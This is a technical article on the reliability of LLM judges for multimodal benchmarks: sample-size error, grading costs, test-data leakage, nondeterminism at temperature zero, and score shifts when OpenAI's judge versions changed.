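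Comparing two models on the same questions is more precise than their separate standard errors suggest. Suppose model A gets 120 of the 218 questions right and model B gets 109, a gap of 5.0 points. If each model had its own set of 218 questions, the standard error of that gap would be 4.8 points. With shared questions, much of the luck cancels out, because an easy question helps both models and a hard one hurts both. Only the questions where one model is right and the other wrong affect the gap. Suppose there are $b = 27$ questions that only A gets right and $c = 16$ that only B gets right. Then

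$$\text{SE}_{\text{gap}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{Q}}\sqrt{\frac{b+c}{Q} - \left(\frac{b-c}{Q}\right)^2} \approx 3.0 \text{ points}$$

That is more than a third smaller, but the gap is still only 1.7 standard errors, and two equally good models could differ by that much by chance. With the same proportions on 5,000 questions, the standard error would be 0.6 points and the gap would be clear.

WildVision-Bench has 500 questions, and Lu and colleagues give 95% intervals that extend about three points on either side of most mid-table scores. GPT-4o, at 89.4, is clearly ahead of GPT-4V, at 80.0. The open model LLaVA-NeXT-34B scored 51.9, with an interval from 48.8 to 54.3. That interval includes 50, the score Claude 3 Sonnet has by definition as the comparison model, so the results don't establish which of the two is better.

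### How large the test sets are, and why

The best-known judge-graded sets of questions about images are small. The first part of LLaVA-Bench has 30 photographs from the COCO collection, and its harder part, In-the-Wild, has 24 images. *VisIT-Bench* (Bitton, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) covers 70 kinds of request, such as advice on redecorating a bathroom or identifying a poker hand. The table shows each set's size, the standard error for a right-or-wrong score near 50%, and the cost of grading the same 20 checkpoints with five repeats at $0.008 a call.

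| Test set | Questions | Standard error | Grading cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Bench (In-the-Wild) | 60 | 6.5 points | $48 |
| LLaVA-Bench (COCO) | 90 | 5.3 points | $72 |
| MM-Vet | 218 | 3.4 points | $174 |
| WildVision-Bench | 500 | 2.2 points | $400 |
| VisIT-Bench | 592 | 2.1 points | $474 |

The last two columns are only rough guides, because LLaVA-Bench and WildVision-Bench don't use right-or-wrong scores, and their judges receive two answers in each call, which makes the calls longer. Still, a set of 60 questions can reveal a large improvement but is too small to reliably reveal a difference of a few points between similar models. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Instruct-Tuned Large Multimodal Models* (2023) used the 60 In-the-Wild questions to compare versions of LLaVA with 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters.

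Test sets that need no judge can be much larger. The multiple-choice set VMCBench, for example, is 15 times the size of VisIT-Bench. Zhang and colleagues, who built VMCBench, criticized grading by a model as costly and unstable.

There is little evidence that judge fees kept the other test sets small. Yu and colleagues name GPT-4 fees as a limitation of MM-Vet, and they set up a free online grading service for researchers at non-profit institutions, paid for through their own API account. But they describe the fees as a burden on people who use the test, which doesn't explain why they stopped at 218 questions.

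The work of writing questions explains the size of VisIT-Bench better than the cost of grading does. Bitton and colleagues aimed for about ten examples of each of 70 kinds of request, choosing to cover many kinds rather than collect more examples of each. They paid crowdworkers $18 an hour to write new requests and to describe each image in enough detail that someone who couldn't see it could carry out the request. GPT-4 wrote a reference answer from each description, and crowdworkers checked it. Of the 678 examples, 592 passed this check. The pass rate was 91.5% for requests about one image but 63.0% for requests about several, so each usable request about several images took more work.

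Different factors probably limited the size of LLaVA-Bench's two parts. The handwritten image descriptions for In-the-Wild took time. But Liu and colleagues generated the COCO questions automatically, three for each photograph, so the work of writing questions can't have limited that part to 90.

Lu and colleagues also had more questions than they used. They removed unsafe images and duplicates from thousands of real conversations, then sampled 500 for variety. They call the result a "fast-evaluation benchmark", so running time probably influenced its size, but they don't present grading fees as the reason.

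Writing test questions can cost far more than grading the answers. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) presents a test of 820 reasoning problems, 229 of which include images or PDF files. Each problem took about 11 hours of work to write, check and supply with an answer, or roughly 9,000 hours in total. Even at VisIT-Bench's $18 an hour, that would cost about $162,000, and *GIM* used specialists in fields such as law and medicine. Grading 20 checkpoints five times on 820 questions would cost $656 at the rate in the table. However, grading has to be paid for every time somebody runs the test, while the problems are written only once.

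### Coverage, cost and leaked test data

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *LMMs-Eval* that a test can't cover many abilities, cost little to run and be free of leaked questions all at once. They call this a trilemma. Their software, also called LMMs-Eval, runs more than 50 multimodal tests with a single command. This makes wide coverage convenient, but a full run takes a long time, and models may have seen many of the questions during training.

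Two existing approaches trade cost against the risk of questions leaking into training data. A public leaderboard with fixed questions can test many abilities cheaply, but those questions can end up in training data. Websites such as the one from Lu and colleagues get new questions from their visitors, so leaks are much less of a problem, but collecting tens of thousands of human votes is expensive.

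To look for leaks, Zhang, Li and colleagues compared test questions with LLaVA's training data. They searched the text for matching sequences of eight words. They also converted each image into 32 tokens and searched for matching sequences of eight tokens. More than 20% overlap turned up in several collections, including ChartQA, VQAv2 and GQA, whose training portions were part of LLaVA's training data. The researchers also found test images, including one from MM-Vet, that were identical to training images. Overlap makes a high score harder to trust, though it doesn't prove that a model remembers the answer.

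The trilemma describes current practice rather than a proven limit, and Zhang, Li and colleagues acknowledge that they assume it can't be solved. One way to ease it is to keep the questions private. Patel and colleagues kept all 820 GIM problems private until they had tested the models on their first leaderboard, and have kept 205 private since. This prevents many leaks without a constant supply of new questions, but the problems were expensive to write.

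Cheaper judges wouldn't solve the cost problem. Zhang, Li and colleagues measured cost as the time that versions of LLaVA needed to complete all the tests on eight A100 GPUs, and much of that time goes into producing the answers, before any judge grades them. *MME-Survey* (2024), a review of multimodal testing, lists the high cost of running so many tests and possible contamination as unsolved problems with LMMs-Eval.

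Zhang, Li and colleagues built two smaller test sets in response. The first, LMMs-Eval Lite, covers 15 existing datasets and shortens most of those with more than 1,500 questions. The aim is to find a subset $V$ of the full set $D$ that gives nearly the same average score:

$$\min_{V} \left| \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{i \in D} S(y_i, \hat{y}_i) - \frac{1}{|V|} \sum_{i \in V} S(y_i, \hat{y}_i) \right|$$

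Here $S$ is the scoring rule, $y_i$ the reference answer and $\hat{y}_i$ the model's answer. Nobody knows a new model's scores in advance, so the selection relies on similarity between questions. One model turns each question's image into a list of numbers, another does the same for its text, and the two lists together serve as the question's coordinates. An algorithm then picks questions so that every question in the full set is close to at least one it picked.

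To test the method, Zhang, Li and colleagues compared scores on the full and shortened sets for six versions of LLaVA. The correlation was 0.99 on TextVQA, 0.98 on AI2D, 0.91 on Flickr30k and 0.87 on SeedBench. It was so low on MME that they kept all of that dataset's questions. These are good results for a developer checking whether the latest checkpoint has improved, but six related models are a small sample, and a high correlation doesn't guarantee that the scores match. Zhang, Li and colleagues recommend using Lite during training, not for full comparisons between model families.

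The second set, LiveBench, replaces its questions every month. A program takes screenshots of news sites and forums, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet extracts the text, the important images and what makes each story new. Models then write questions with grading criteria, revise them and rate the results. People remove unsuitable questions. GPT-4o grades the answers from 1 to 10, using a reference answer and the criteria.

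LiveBench is the clearest case of cost limiting the size of a judge-graded set. Zhang, Li and colleagues collect about 500 questions a month and keep only 100 to 300, which they describe as a balance between the cost of collecting data and the efficiency of testing. A set that small can't reliably rank models with scores as close as those from September 2024, when GPT-4o scored 92.0, GPT-4o mini 91.9 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 90.3. GPT-4o was also grading its own answers. Because the questions change each month, models' scores from different months aren't directly comparable.

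### Whether falling prices have solved the problem

For a simple test like MM-Vet, judge fees matter much less now than they did in 2023. Claude Opus 5.5 costs a little over a quarter as much per token as Opus 4.1, and Haiku 5.5 costs 1/150 as much as Opus 4.1. At Haiku 5.5's prices, the 21,800 calls cost about $4, less than almost anything else involved in training 20 checkpoints. A developer would still need to check that Haiku grades those answers well.

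But prices don't always fall. Google's batch price for input to one Gemini model is due to double on 1 January 2027, from $0.375 to $0.75 per million tokens. More importantly, cost also depends on the number of tokens, and newer ways of grading use many more.

One reason is that many recent judges reason before they give a score. If Opus 5.5 writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning in addition to the 200 in the worked example, the price of a text-only call rises from $0.008 to $0.048. The 500,000 calls then cost $24,000, compared with $15,000 for Opus 4.1 without reasoning. With 1,300 tokens of output, an Opus 5.5 call already costs as much as the Opus 4.1 call without reasoning.

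Detailed grading criteria add calls to the judge. In GIM, 528 of the 820 problems come with a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain. The median rubric has six items, and the judge grades each one in its own call. The maze problem, for example, has one item for each of the five correct turns and another for presenting them as a numbered list. Grading the items separately gives partial credit for a route that starts well, but takes six calls instead of one.

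Including the other 292 problems, which need only one verdict each, GIM requires more than 4,000 calls for one judge to grade one full set of answers. Patel and colleagues have each model answer every problem five times, which raises the total to more than 20,000 calls. They grade every answer with a panel of five judges: one open-weight model, Gemma 4 31B, and four closed ones, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku and two versions of Google's Gemini Flash. This takes more than 100,000 calls for one model at one reasoning setting, and they tested 53 such combinations, including a pilot with people using AI.

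Patel and colleagues estimate that one judge uses about 20 million tokens per combination, or roughly 1,000 per call. At Opus 5.5's prices, that would cost between $80 and $400, depending on how many of the tokens are output. Five judges would cost $400 to $2,000 per combination, or $18,800 to $94,000 for all 47 combinations on the leaderboard. At Haiku 5.5's prices, the leaderboard would cost about $470 to $2,350. Patel and colleagues used smaller models as judges, so they probably paid much less than the Opus figures.

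The panel would also use more tokens for grading than the tested model uses for answering, which reverses the usual balance. The tested model uses about 56 million tokens per combination, nearly three times as many as one judge, but five judges would use around 100 million. Even with cheap judges, Patel and colleagues name the number of calls as a limitation and say that making the panel cheaper is their top priority. They plan to test whether a judge can grade several rubric items in one call without changing the scores.

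Over time, this kind of grading can cost more than writing the questions. If five judges grade five answers from each of 20 checkpoints on six rubric items, one problem takes 3,000 calls per round of development, or $24 at $0.008 a call. Writing the problem would take 11 hours, or $198 at $18 an hour. The developer would have spent more on grading than on writing after about eight rounds, or in the second round if every call included 2,000 tokens of reasoning.

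However, a developer with a new model can pay for one judge instead of all five. GIM's judges mostly agreed on which models were better, but their average scores differed by up to 8.2 percentage points. Patel and colleagues used the panel's grades to estimate how lenient each judge was, and published a correction for each judge. With its correction, any one of the five judges ranked every combination within three places of its full-panel rank.

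A single judge costs less than the panel, but its scores on GIM's ability scale differed from the panel's by about 0.13 on average. The top two settings of GPT-5.4 Pro are only 0.012 apart, so a single judge can't settle comparisons that close. The published corrections also apply only to those five judges. Adding a sixth would mean grading the stored answers with it and calculating a new correction. Repeating the original procedure in full would take more than a million calls.

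## Why the same judge scores the same answer differently on a second run

A score is repeatable if the same team gets it again with the same judge, prompt and settings. It is accurate if it matches what careful human graders would give, and reproducible if another team can get it by following the published description of the test. When a judge gives the same answer a different score on a second run, the score is not repeatable. This variation has several causes, and a developer who uses a closed judge can remove only some of them.

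### Random choice of words

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a number $z_i$ for every token that could come next, and the software turns these numbers into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

When the temperature $T$ is above zero, the software draws each token of the judge's reply at random, and a higher $T$ gives less probable tokens a better chance. Suppose the judge is about to write its score and the only candidates are "4", with a logit (the model's raw value for a token) of $z = 2$, and "3", with $z = 1$. At $T = 1$, the software picks "4" 73% of the time and "3" 27% of the time. At $T = 0.5$, the split is 88% to 12%. Two identical requests can therefore return different scores. At $T = 0$, the software always takes the most probable token.

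Lowering the temperature removes much of the variation, but usually not all of it. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 judges grade the same school essays several times at a temperature of 0.7, then repeated some of the grading at zero. Random sampling accounted for 38% to 100% of the variance between runs, depending on the judge. Only one judge became fully consistent at zero.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

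Computers store most of a model's numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits can get two different results when it adds 1230, 4 and 4. If it starts from the left, 1230 + 4 = 1234, which it rounds to 1230, and adding the other 4 gives 1230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, 1230 + 8 = 1238, which it rounds to 1240. Real chips keep more digits, but a model performs billions of such additions for each token.

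That alone wouldn't make the output vary, because a computer could use the same order every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why the order changes. Thinking Machines repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip and got results identical to the last bit. This is evidence against the common explanation that the order changes because a chip's many cores finish their work unpredictably.

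The main cause is the way servers group requests. To use its chips efficiently, a server processes requests from several customers together, in a batch. With a large batch, each core can work through a whole sum. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software may split one sum between several cores and add up the partial results. This changes the order of the additions, and therefore the rounding. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, so the judge's reply can too.

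The differences are tiny, and they change the text only when the two most probable tokens are almost tied. A long reply is likely to contain at least one such near-tie. Thinking Machines asked an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. The replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 replies gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". By the 1,000-token limit there were 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times.

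Thinking Machines then changed the software so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 replies were identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, the change increased the time needed for 1,000 short replies from 26 seconds to 42. Only a server's operator can make this change, so users of a closed judge depend on the provider to do it.

Hidden reasoning may be another source of variation in reasoning models. *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video*, a 2026 paper, attributes changing verdicts at temperature zero to this reasoning, which the model still samples at random before it answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro classified the same 43 home video clips five times, and its accuracy differed by 7 percentage points, or about three clips, between the best run and the worst. The paper didn't separate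 the effect of hidden reasoning from that of batching.

### How one word changes a score

Everything a model writes becomes part of the input for the next token. Suppose a judge has to explain its verdict before giving a score from 1 to 5, and the answer it is scoring describes the man ironing on a taxi but leaves out the taxi's colour. The explanation could begin "The answer correctly" or "The answer omits", and the two are almost equally probable, so a tiny rounding difference can decide which one the judge writes. After "correctly", the judge is likely to list what the answer got right and give it a 4, whereas after "omits" it is likely to describe the missing colour and may give it a 3.

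A judge can word its explanation differently on each run and still reach the same verdict. In *CLEV* (2025), a GPT model judged 100 short factual answers as true or false five times each. Its explanations often cited different facts, but all 100 verdicts stayed the same. A clearly correct answer leaves less room for doubt than a long answer graded from 1 to 10, which can easily fall between two scores.

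### What seeds and fingerprints promise

Computers produce random draws from a starting number, called a seed. The same seed produces the same draws, which select the same tokens if the probabilities are also the same. But if a different batch size changes the probabilities slightly, the same draw can select a different token.

In its guide to the seed setting, OpenAI promises only a "best effort" at deterministic outputs and does not guarantee them. Each reply includes a system fingerprint, a code that identifies the configuration of OpenAI's servers. OpenAI may update that configuration a few times a year. If the seed, the other settings and the fingerprint all match, OpenAI says outputs will "mostly be identical". Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud, says that some variation is "not uncommon" even when the seed and the fingerprint match.

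A developer can tell from a new fingerprint that something has changed, but the score can still differ when the fingerprint stays the same. OpenAI may also be phasing out the seed parameter. A user reports in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* that it is deprecated in the Chat Completions interface and missing from the Responses interface.

### How repeatable multimodal judges are

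Multimodal judges usually give nearly the same average on a second run, even when some individual scores change. In *Look Before You Commit* (2026), GPT-4o graded one set of LLaVA-Bench answers three times, with totals of 32.1, 32.2 and 31.7. *Remote Sensing-Oriented World Model* (2025) had GPT-4o score results on image tasks from 0 to 10, five times each. 88.2% of the results got the same score every time, and 1.1% varied by 2 points or more. In *Text2Vis* (2025), GPT-4o graded 236 samples of charts and answers five times, and about 97.5% kept the same pass or fail result.

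*ReFigBench* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these tests. AI agents rebuilt scientific figures as PowerPoint slides, and a dated snapshot of GPT-5.4 compared each slide with the original. It graded all 10,000 slides three times on a 100-point scale. The average for each group of 1,000 slides moved by at most 0.4 points between runs, but the typical standard deviation for a single slide across runs was between 3.0 and 3.8 points. Run-to-run variation could therefore explain a 3-point gap between two slides, but not one between two group averages.

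Consistency also depends on the form of grading. *Judge Anything* measured it over four repeats, on a scale where 1 is best. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 0.90 when choosing between two answers but 0.763 when scoring one at a time.

### How repeatable text judges are

Studies of text judges are more detailed. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four closed judges ten times each at temperature zero, all on Google's cloud. The judges compared answers from ten models with those of a fixed reference model on two question sets, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2. The table shows how often two runs gave different verdicts on the same comparison.

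| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

On Arena-Hard, Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of comparisons. On the rest, any two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. These were probably close calls, and the changed verdicts mostly cancelled out in the totals, so the top five in Gemini's ranking were the same in every run. Sonnet 4.5 was less consistent, and its top three differed in more than half of all pairs of runs.

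In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) found more variation with two small OpenAI judges at a temperature of 1. Each judge compared 29 pairs of answers 50 times, and on average 13.6% of its verdicts differed from its majority verdict on that pair. This figure isn't directly comparable with Ayyagari's. If a judge splits nine to one over ten runs, Yagubyan's measure gives 10%, while Ayyagari's gives 20%, because nine of the 45 possible pairs of runs disagree. Yagubyan also chose answers of similar quality and shuffled their order between trials, so position bias may have caused some of the changes.

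### When repeats help and when more questions help

Two kinds of variance affect the average score on a test. Let $\sigma_q^2$ be the variance between questions, after averaging out any differences between runs, and $\sigma_r^2$ the variance between runs on the same question. With $n$ questions, each graded $R$ times, the variance of the average is

$$\text{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{nR}$$

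The first term is the sampling error from the limited number of questions. Repeats reduce only the second.

Sunkavalli's results provide realistic numbers. The judges graded 977 Brazilian exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. For a typical judge, the variance between essays was about 18,270 and the variance between runs was 1,877. If the essays are treated as independent, the formula gives these standard errors for the average score:

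| Design | Calls to the judge | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 essays, graded once | 100 | 14.2 points |
| 100 essays, graded five times | 500 | 13.7 points |
| 500 essays, graded once | 500 | 6.3 points |

Even unlimited repeats on 100 essays would reduce the error only to 13.5 points. For a fixed number of calls, new questions always reduce the variance at least as much as repeats do, because they shrink both the between-question and the between-run terms. Repeats make sense when new questions are hard to get, or when the variance between runs is large compared with the variance between questions.

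The second condition is more common when a developer compares two similar models on the same questions. Much of the variance between questions cancels out, but both gradings still vary from run to run. Suppose answers score between 0 and 1, the difference between the models' scores has a variance of 0.04 between questions, and the two gradings together add 0.04 between runs. With 218 questions, the standard error of the average difference is 1.9 percentage points if each answer is graded once and 1.5 if it is graded five times. That improvement is worth a few dollars, although grading 1,090 questions once would reduce the error to 0.9.

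Grading the same answers several times can also make a small difference look more certain than it is, because the gradings are not independent tests of the method that produced the answers. *Look Before You Commit* compared two variants of a method for generating answers. One scored higher in all three gradings, by 0.27 points on average, but the uncertainty interval for that lead ran from about −2.0 to +2.5.

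Ayyagari measured the error from the judge's inconsistency separately from the error due to the limited number of questions. With Gemini as the judge, six of the nine gaps between neighbouring models on Arena-Hard were too small to be reliable. Six would still have been unreliable with a perfectly consistent judge, because the main problem was the limited number of questions.

When a single verdict matters, such as whether to reject a particular answer, $n$ is 1 and the noise can't average out across questions. Yagubyan estimated that a majority vote needs 11 trials on average to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from 50 trials. The formula also assumes that runs vary independently. If a provider changes its serving platform, five gradings the next day will all include the effect of the change.

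### Steadier but not more accurate

Averaging repeated calls brings a score closer to the judge's own long-run average, which may be far from the human score. The average squared error against people has roughly three parts:

$$\text{MSE} \approx b^2 + \sigma_d^2 + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{R}$$

Here $b$ is how much harsher or more lenient the judge is, on average, than people, and $\sigma_d^2$ covers lasting disagreements about particular answers, including errors in the human scores. Repeated runs reduce only the last term.

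In Sunkavalli's August 2026 audit, nine of the 12 judges were consistent enough to meet a common reliability standard with one call, and the other three needed two. None came close to the human scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked essays 189 points too low on average, and its typical error was 243 points after averaging three calls. Assuming the average run-to-run variance across all the judges, that error would be about 246 points with one call and 242 with unlimited calls. On three of four sets of English essays, even the best judge's typical error was larger than the typical difference between two trained human graders.

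*Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) found an even wider gap between a judge's agreement with itself and its agreement with people. The judge marked passages in AI-generated stories, and the overlap between its runs averaged 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1. For stories in Hausa, its overlap with passages marked by people was 0.08 when the boundaries had to match exactly and 0.20 when partial matches counted. People also agreed with each other much less than the judge agreed with itself, so some of the mismatch comes from the difficulty of the task.

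Averaging repeated scores can still improve accuracy when random noise decides close cases. Fan and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's preferences between slides with people's. Agreement was 72.4% with one grading and 75.1% with the average of three. The second figure leaves out 39 comparisons in which the averages were tied, but counting them all as misses would still give about 74%. Averaging removed some noise from GPT-5.4's scores, but it couldn't correct for preferences that appeared in every run.

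### When another team runs the test

Another team may get different scores by using a different judge, even if each judge is repeatable. When Ayyagari had judges rate the same text answers from 1 to 10, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an average of 9.58, varying by about 0.04, while Claude Haiku 4.5 gave an average of 7.90. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) found a similar problem with open-ended answers about videos. An answer counted as correct if the judge gave it at least 80 points, and a Claude judge and an OpenAI judge differed by as much as 11.9 percentage points on the same answers.

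The same judge can also give another team different results if the prompt isn't published in full. Yagubyan reworded a grading prompt without changing its meaning, and the majority verdict changed in 25% of cases. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) compared this kind of change with run-to-run variation on Arena-Hard. Running the same setup again changed 21.2% of outcomes on individual questions but moved the total by only about a point. Asking the judge for only a verdict label changed a further 28.2% of outcomes and lowered the total by 4.09 points. If a team published only its judge's name and its own run-to-run variation, readers would have no reason to expect a difference that large.

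## Multimodal test scores that moved when the provider changed the judge

Rerunning the same judge usually changes the average score by no more than about a point, but switching to another version of the same model can change it by more than ten points. Papers from 2024 and 2025 measured this on image and video tests by having different versions of an OpenAI judge grade the same models. A user of MM-Vet also reported a drop in score even though the judge's name had not changed.

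### One alias and three judges

The Video-ChatGPT grading script calls its judge by the alias gpt-3.5-turbo, and later video papers reused the script unchanged. In 2024, Wu listed the models behind the alias: a March 2023 version at first, the June 2023 version from 26 June 2023 to 15 February 2024, and the January 2024 version from 16 February 2024. OpenAI had announced that the alias would switch to a November version in December 2023, but in Wu's list that version never became the default.

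Wu then used these versions to grade FreeVA, a method that shows a few frames of a video to an image model, LLaVA-1.5, without training it on video. The table gives the percentage of yes verdicts for the 13-billion-parameter model on three collections of video questions.

| Version of GPT-3.5 Turbo | MSVD-QA | MSRVTT-QA | ActivityNet-QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 82.4 | 73.6 | 59.1 |
| June 2023 | 71.8 | 59.2 | 54.5 |
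| November 2023 (never the default) | 74.4 | not reported | 54.4 |
| January 2024 | 74.4 | 61.1 | 51.6 |

The change from March to June lowered the score by 10.6 points on MSVD-QA, 14.4 on MSRVTT-QA and 4.6 on ActivityNet-QA. The change from June to January then raised the score by 2.6 points on MSVD-QA and 1.9 on MSRVTT-QA, but lowered it by 2.9 on ActivityNet-QA. No single correction could convert June scores into January scores, because the scores did not all move in the same direction.

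Every version of the judge probably graded the same stored answers, though Wu doesn't say so outright. The test grades saved answers, so there was no need to produce new ones, and new answers from an unchanged model would be unlikely to move the total by ten points.

Run-to-run variation is also too small to explain the shifts. ActivityNet-QA has 8,000 test questions, so a drop of 2.9 points means about 230 more verdicts changed from yes to no than from no to yes. If the judge changed one verdict in five at random between runs, 1,600 verdicts would change, but in both directions, so gains and losses would typically differ by about 40 answers, or half a point.

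The judge's yes-or-no verdicts and its scores from 0 to 5 didn't always move together. Between June and January, the share of yes verdicts on ActivityNet-QA fell by 2.9 points while the average score rose from 3.46 to 3.54. On MSVD-QA, the November and January versions accepted the same percentage of answers, but the average score was 3.95 with one and 4.06 with the other. The January judge could therefore look harsher in a paper that reported only accuracy than in one that reported only the average score.

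On the five-aspect test of longer generated text, no aspect's score changed by more than 0.02 points across the three default versions. The use of a scale instead of a verdict can't fully explain this stability, because the average score on MSVD-QA, also on a scale up to 5, moved by 0.26 between June and January. Wu offers no explanation, but scores on the question collections may have changed more because the reference answers are one word long, which leaves the judge to decide how much extra text a correct answer may contain.

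Scores on the five-aspect test can still change with the judge. Three versions of GPT-3.5 happened to agree, but GPT-4 gave very different scores in the experiment with stock apologies.

### Seven models under three versions

Wu's table covers only one method, so it can't show whether a change of judge affects all models equally. Zhang and colleagues tested this when they introduced two video models. They trained LLaVA-Hound-SFT on questions and answers about videos. To produce LLaVA-Hound-DPO, they trained that model further to favour answers that ChatGPT had scored 3 or higher over answers it had scored lower.

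They graded both models and five others with the March, June and November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5. The table shows average accuracy across MSVD-QA, MSRVTT-QA and TGIF-QA, a set of questions about short animated clips.

| Model | March | June | November | Rank under all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Hound-DPO | 82.03 | 70.75 | 77.61 | 1 |
| LLaVA-Hound-SFT | 74.83 | 62.65 | 67.76 | 2 |
| LLaMA-VID 13B | 72.36 | 61.65 | 64.22 | 3 |
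| LLaMA-VID 7B | 71.17 | 60.19 | 63.10 | 4 |
| Video-LLaVA | 71.02 | 59.70 | 62.89 | 5 |
| Video-ChatGPT | 68.87 | 58.43 | 60.96 | 6 |
| Chat-UniVi | 68.39 | 56.39 | 58.47 | 7 |

The ranking is the same under each version of the judge, although every score fell by 10 to 13 points between the March and June versions. Some models scored almost the same. For example, LLaMA-VID 7B led Video-LLaVA by 0.15 points under the March version and 0.21 under the November version, so a slightly different set of questions could easily have reversed their order.

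The gaps between models were less stable than their order. Zhang and colleagues report that the extra training raised accuracy by 8.1 points, the difference between their two models under the June version of the judge. The difference would have been 7.2 points with the March version and nearly 9.9 with the November one. Anyone deciding whether the extra training was worth its cost would have had a noticeably different estimate of the gain with each version.

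LLaVA-Hound-DPO's lead over LLaVA-Hound-SFT was smallest when the March version was the judge, even though that version supplied the scores for LLaVA-Hound-DPO's training. This isn't good evidence against a bias, because the March version accepted so many answers from every model that there was less room for a large lead.

The effect of changing the judge varied more between models on individual datasets. On TGIF-QA, the November version scored LLaVA-Hound-DPO 8.6 points higher than the June version did, but Video-ChatGPT 0.1 points lower.

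The ranking on MSRVTT-QA also changed. LLaVA-Hound-SFT came second under the March version with 73.85%. Under the June version it fell to 58.73% and tied for fifth with LLaMA-VID 7B, behind LLaMA-VID 13B, Video-LLaVA and Video-ChatGPT. It was second again under the November version. The differences were mostly small, but its 2.2-point lead over Video-ChatGPT under the March version became a 0.2-point deficit under the June version.

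By average score, LLaVA-Hound-SFT was sixth of seven on MSRVTT-QA under all three versions of the judge, even when it was second by accuracy. It seems to have produced many answers that the judge marked correct but didn't score highly. Such answers are close to the line between yes and no, so they would be the most likely to change to no under a stricter version. The published averages fit this explanation, but checking it would require the individual verdicts.

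### False comparisons between papers

Most papers on video models copy other models' scores from earlier papers into a table with their own, without grading the other models' answers again. If the judge's alias pointed to a different model when an earlier paper was written, the scores in the table come from different judges as well as different video models.

Wu's table of published results shows that comparing scores from different judge versions can reverse a ranking. VaQuitA, a video model from 2023, scored 74.6 on MSVD-QA, and its paper named the March version as the judge. FreeVA's 13B model scored 71.8 under the June version, which would put it 2.8 points behind VaQuitA, but 82.4 under the March version, which puts it 7.8 points ahead. On MSRVTT-QA, the same mismatch would turn FreeVA's lead of 5.0 points into a deficit of 9.4.

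Comparing scores from different judge versions can also exaggerate a real lead. Video-LLaVA, which was trained on hundreds of thousands of videos, has a published score of 70.7 on MSVD-QA, probably from the June version. FreeVA's smaller 7B model scored 71.2 with that version, half a point higher. If Wu had graded FreeVA with the March version and copied Video-LLaVA's published score, the lead would have appeared to be 10.8 points.

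"Probably" is necessary because many papers didn't name the version. Wu inferred it from each paper's date and marked those entries with an asterisk. This method is sensible but can go wrong. For example, Wu assigns the MovieChat model's results to the January 2024 version, although the MovieChat paper first came out in July 2023. The results could come from a later revision of the paper, but the date alone can't confirm that.

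For the LLaVA-Hound comparison, Zhang and colleagues instead ran Video-LLaVA themselves, graded its answers with all three versions of the judge and looked for the version that came closest to the published scores. On MSVD-QA, the June version gave 71.75, close to the published 70.7, while the March version gave 81.44. They therefore chose the June version for their main comparison.

This works only if the judge is the main difference between the new run and the old one. On TGIF-QA it clearly wasn't, because Video-LLaVA's published score is 70.0 and none of the three judge versions gave it more than 58.34 in the new run. On MSVD-QA, Video-ChatGPT's published score is 64.9, which Wu attributes to the March version, but that version gave it 78.62 in the new run. The two teams may have used different questions, frames or settings for the video model. The judge's version is one reason why scores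 from different papers don't match, but it can't be the only one.

Naming the judge version helps, but a table can still include copied scores that came from other versions. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *SlowFast-LLaVA*, cited Wu's warning and used the January 2024 version "to perform a fair comparison". Their comparison with FreeVA is fair in this respect, because the 73.8 they list for it on MSVD-QA also comes from the January version. But their table also includes Video-ChatGPT's 64.9 and Video-LLaVA's 70.7, which match the figures Wu attributes to earlier versions.

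Their own 7B model scored 79.1, or 8.4 points more than Video-LLaVA. Wu's 7B model gained 2.6 points on this collection when the January version replaced the June one, so a few points of the lead may come from the judge. On ActivityNet-QA, Wu's model lost 2.5 points, so the new model's 10.2-point lead over Video-LLaVA there may be too small. Corrections of this size wouldn't reverse either result, but the true leads remain unknown.

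A year later, some of the same researchers handled the problem more carefully. In *SlowFast-LLaVA-1.5*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2025) again used the January 2024 version, but they marked results from the June version or an unknown one with a symbol and said those results can't be compared directly with their own.

The warning matters for one of their closest rivals, LinVT-Blip3-4B, which has a marked score of 58.9 on ActivityNet-QA. Their 3B model scored 55.5. The gap of 3.4 points is only slightly larger than the 2.9 points that Wu's 13B model lost on the same collection between the June and January versions of the judge, so LinVT-Blip3-4B may be better, or the two may be almost equal. To find out, someone would need to grade LinVT-Blip3-4B's answers with the January version, using either stored answers or a new run of the model. Grading everything with the June version was no longer a lasting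 solution because OpenAI had already deprecated it.

### Two snapshots of GPT-4o on MM-Vet

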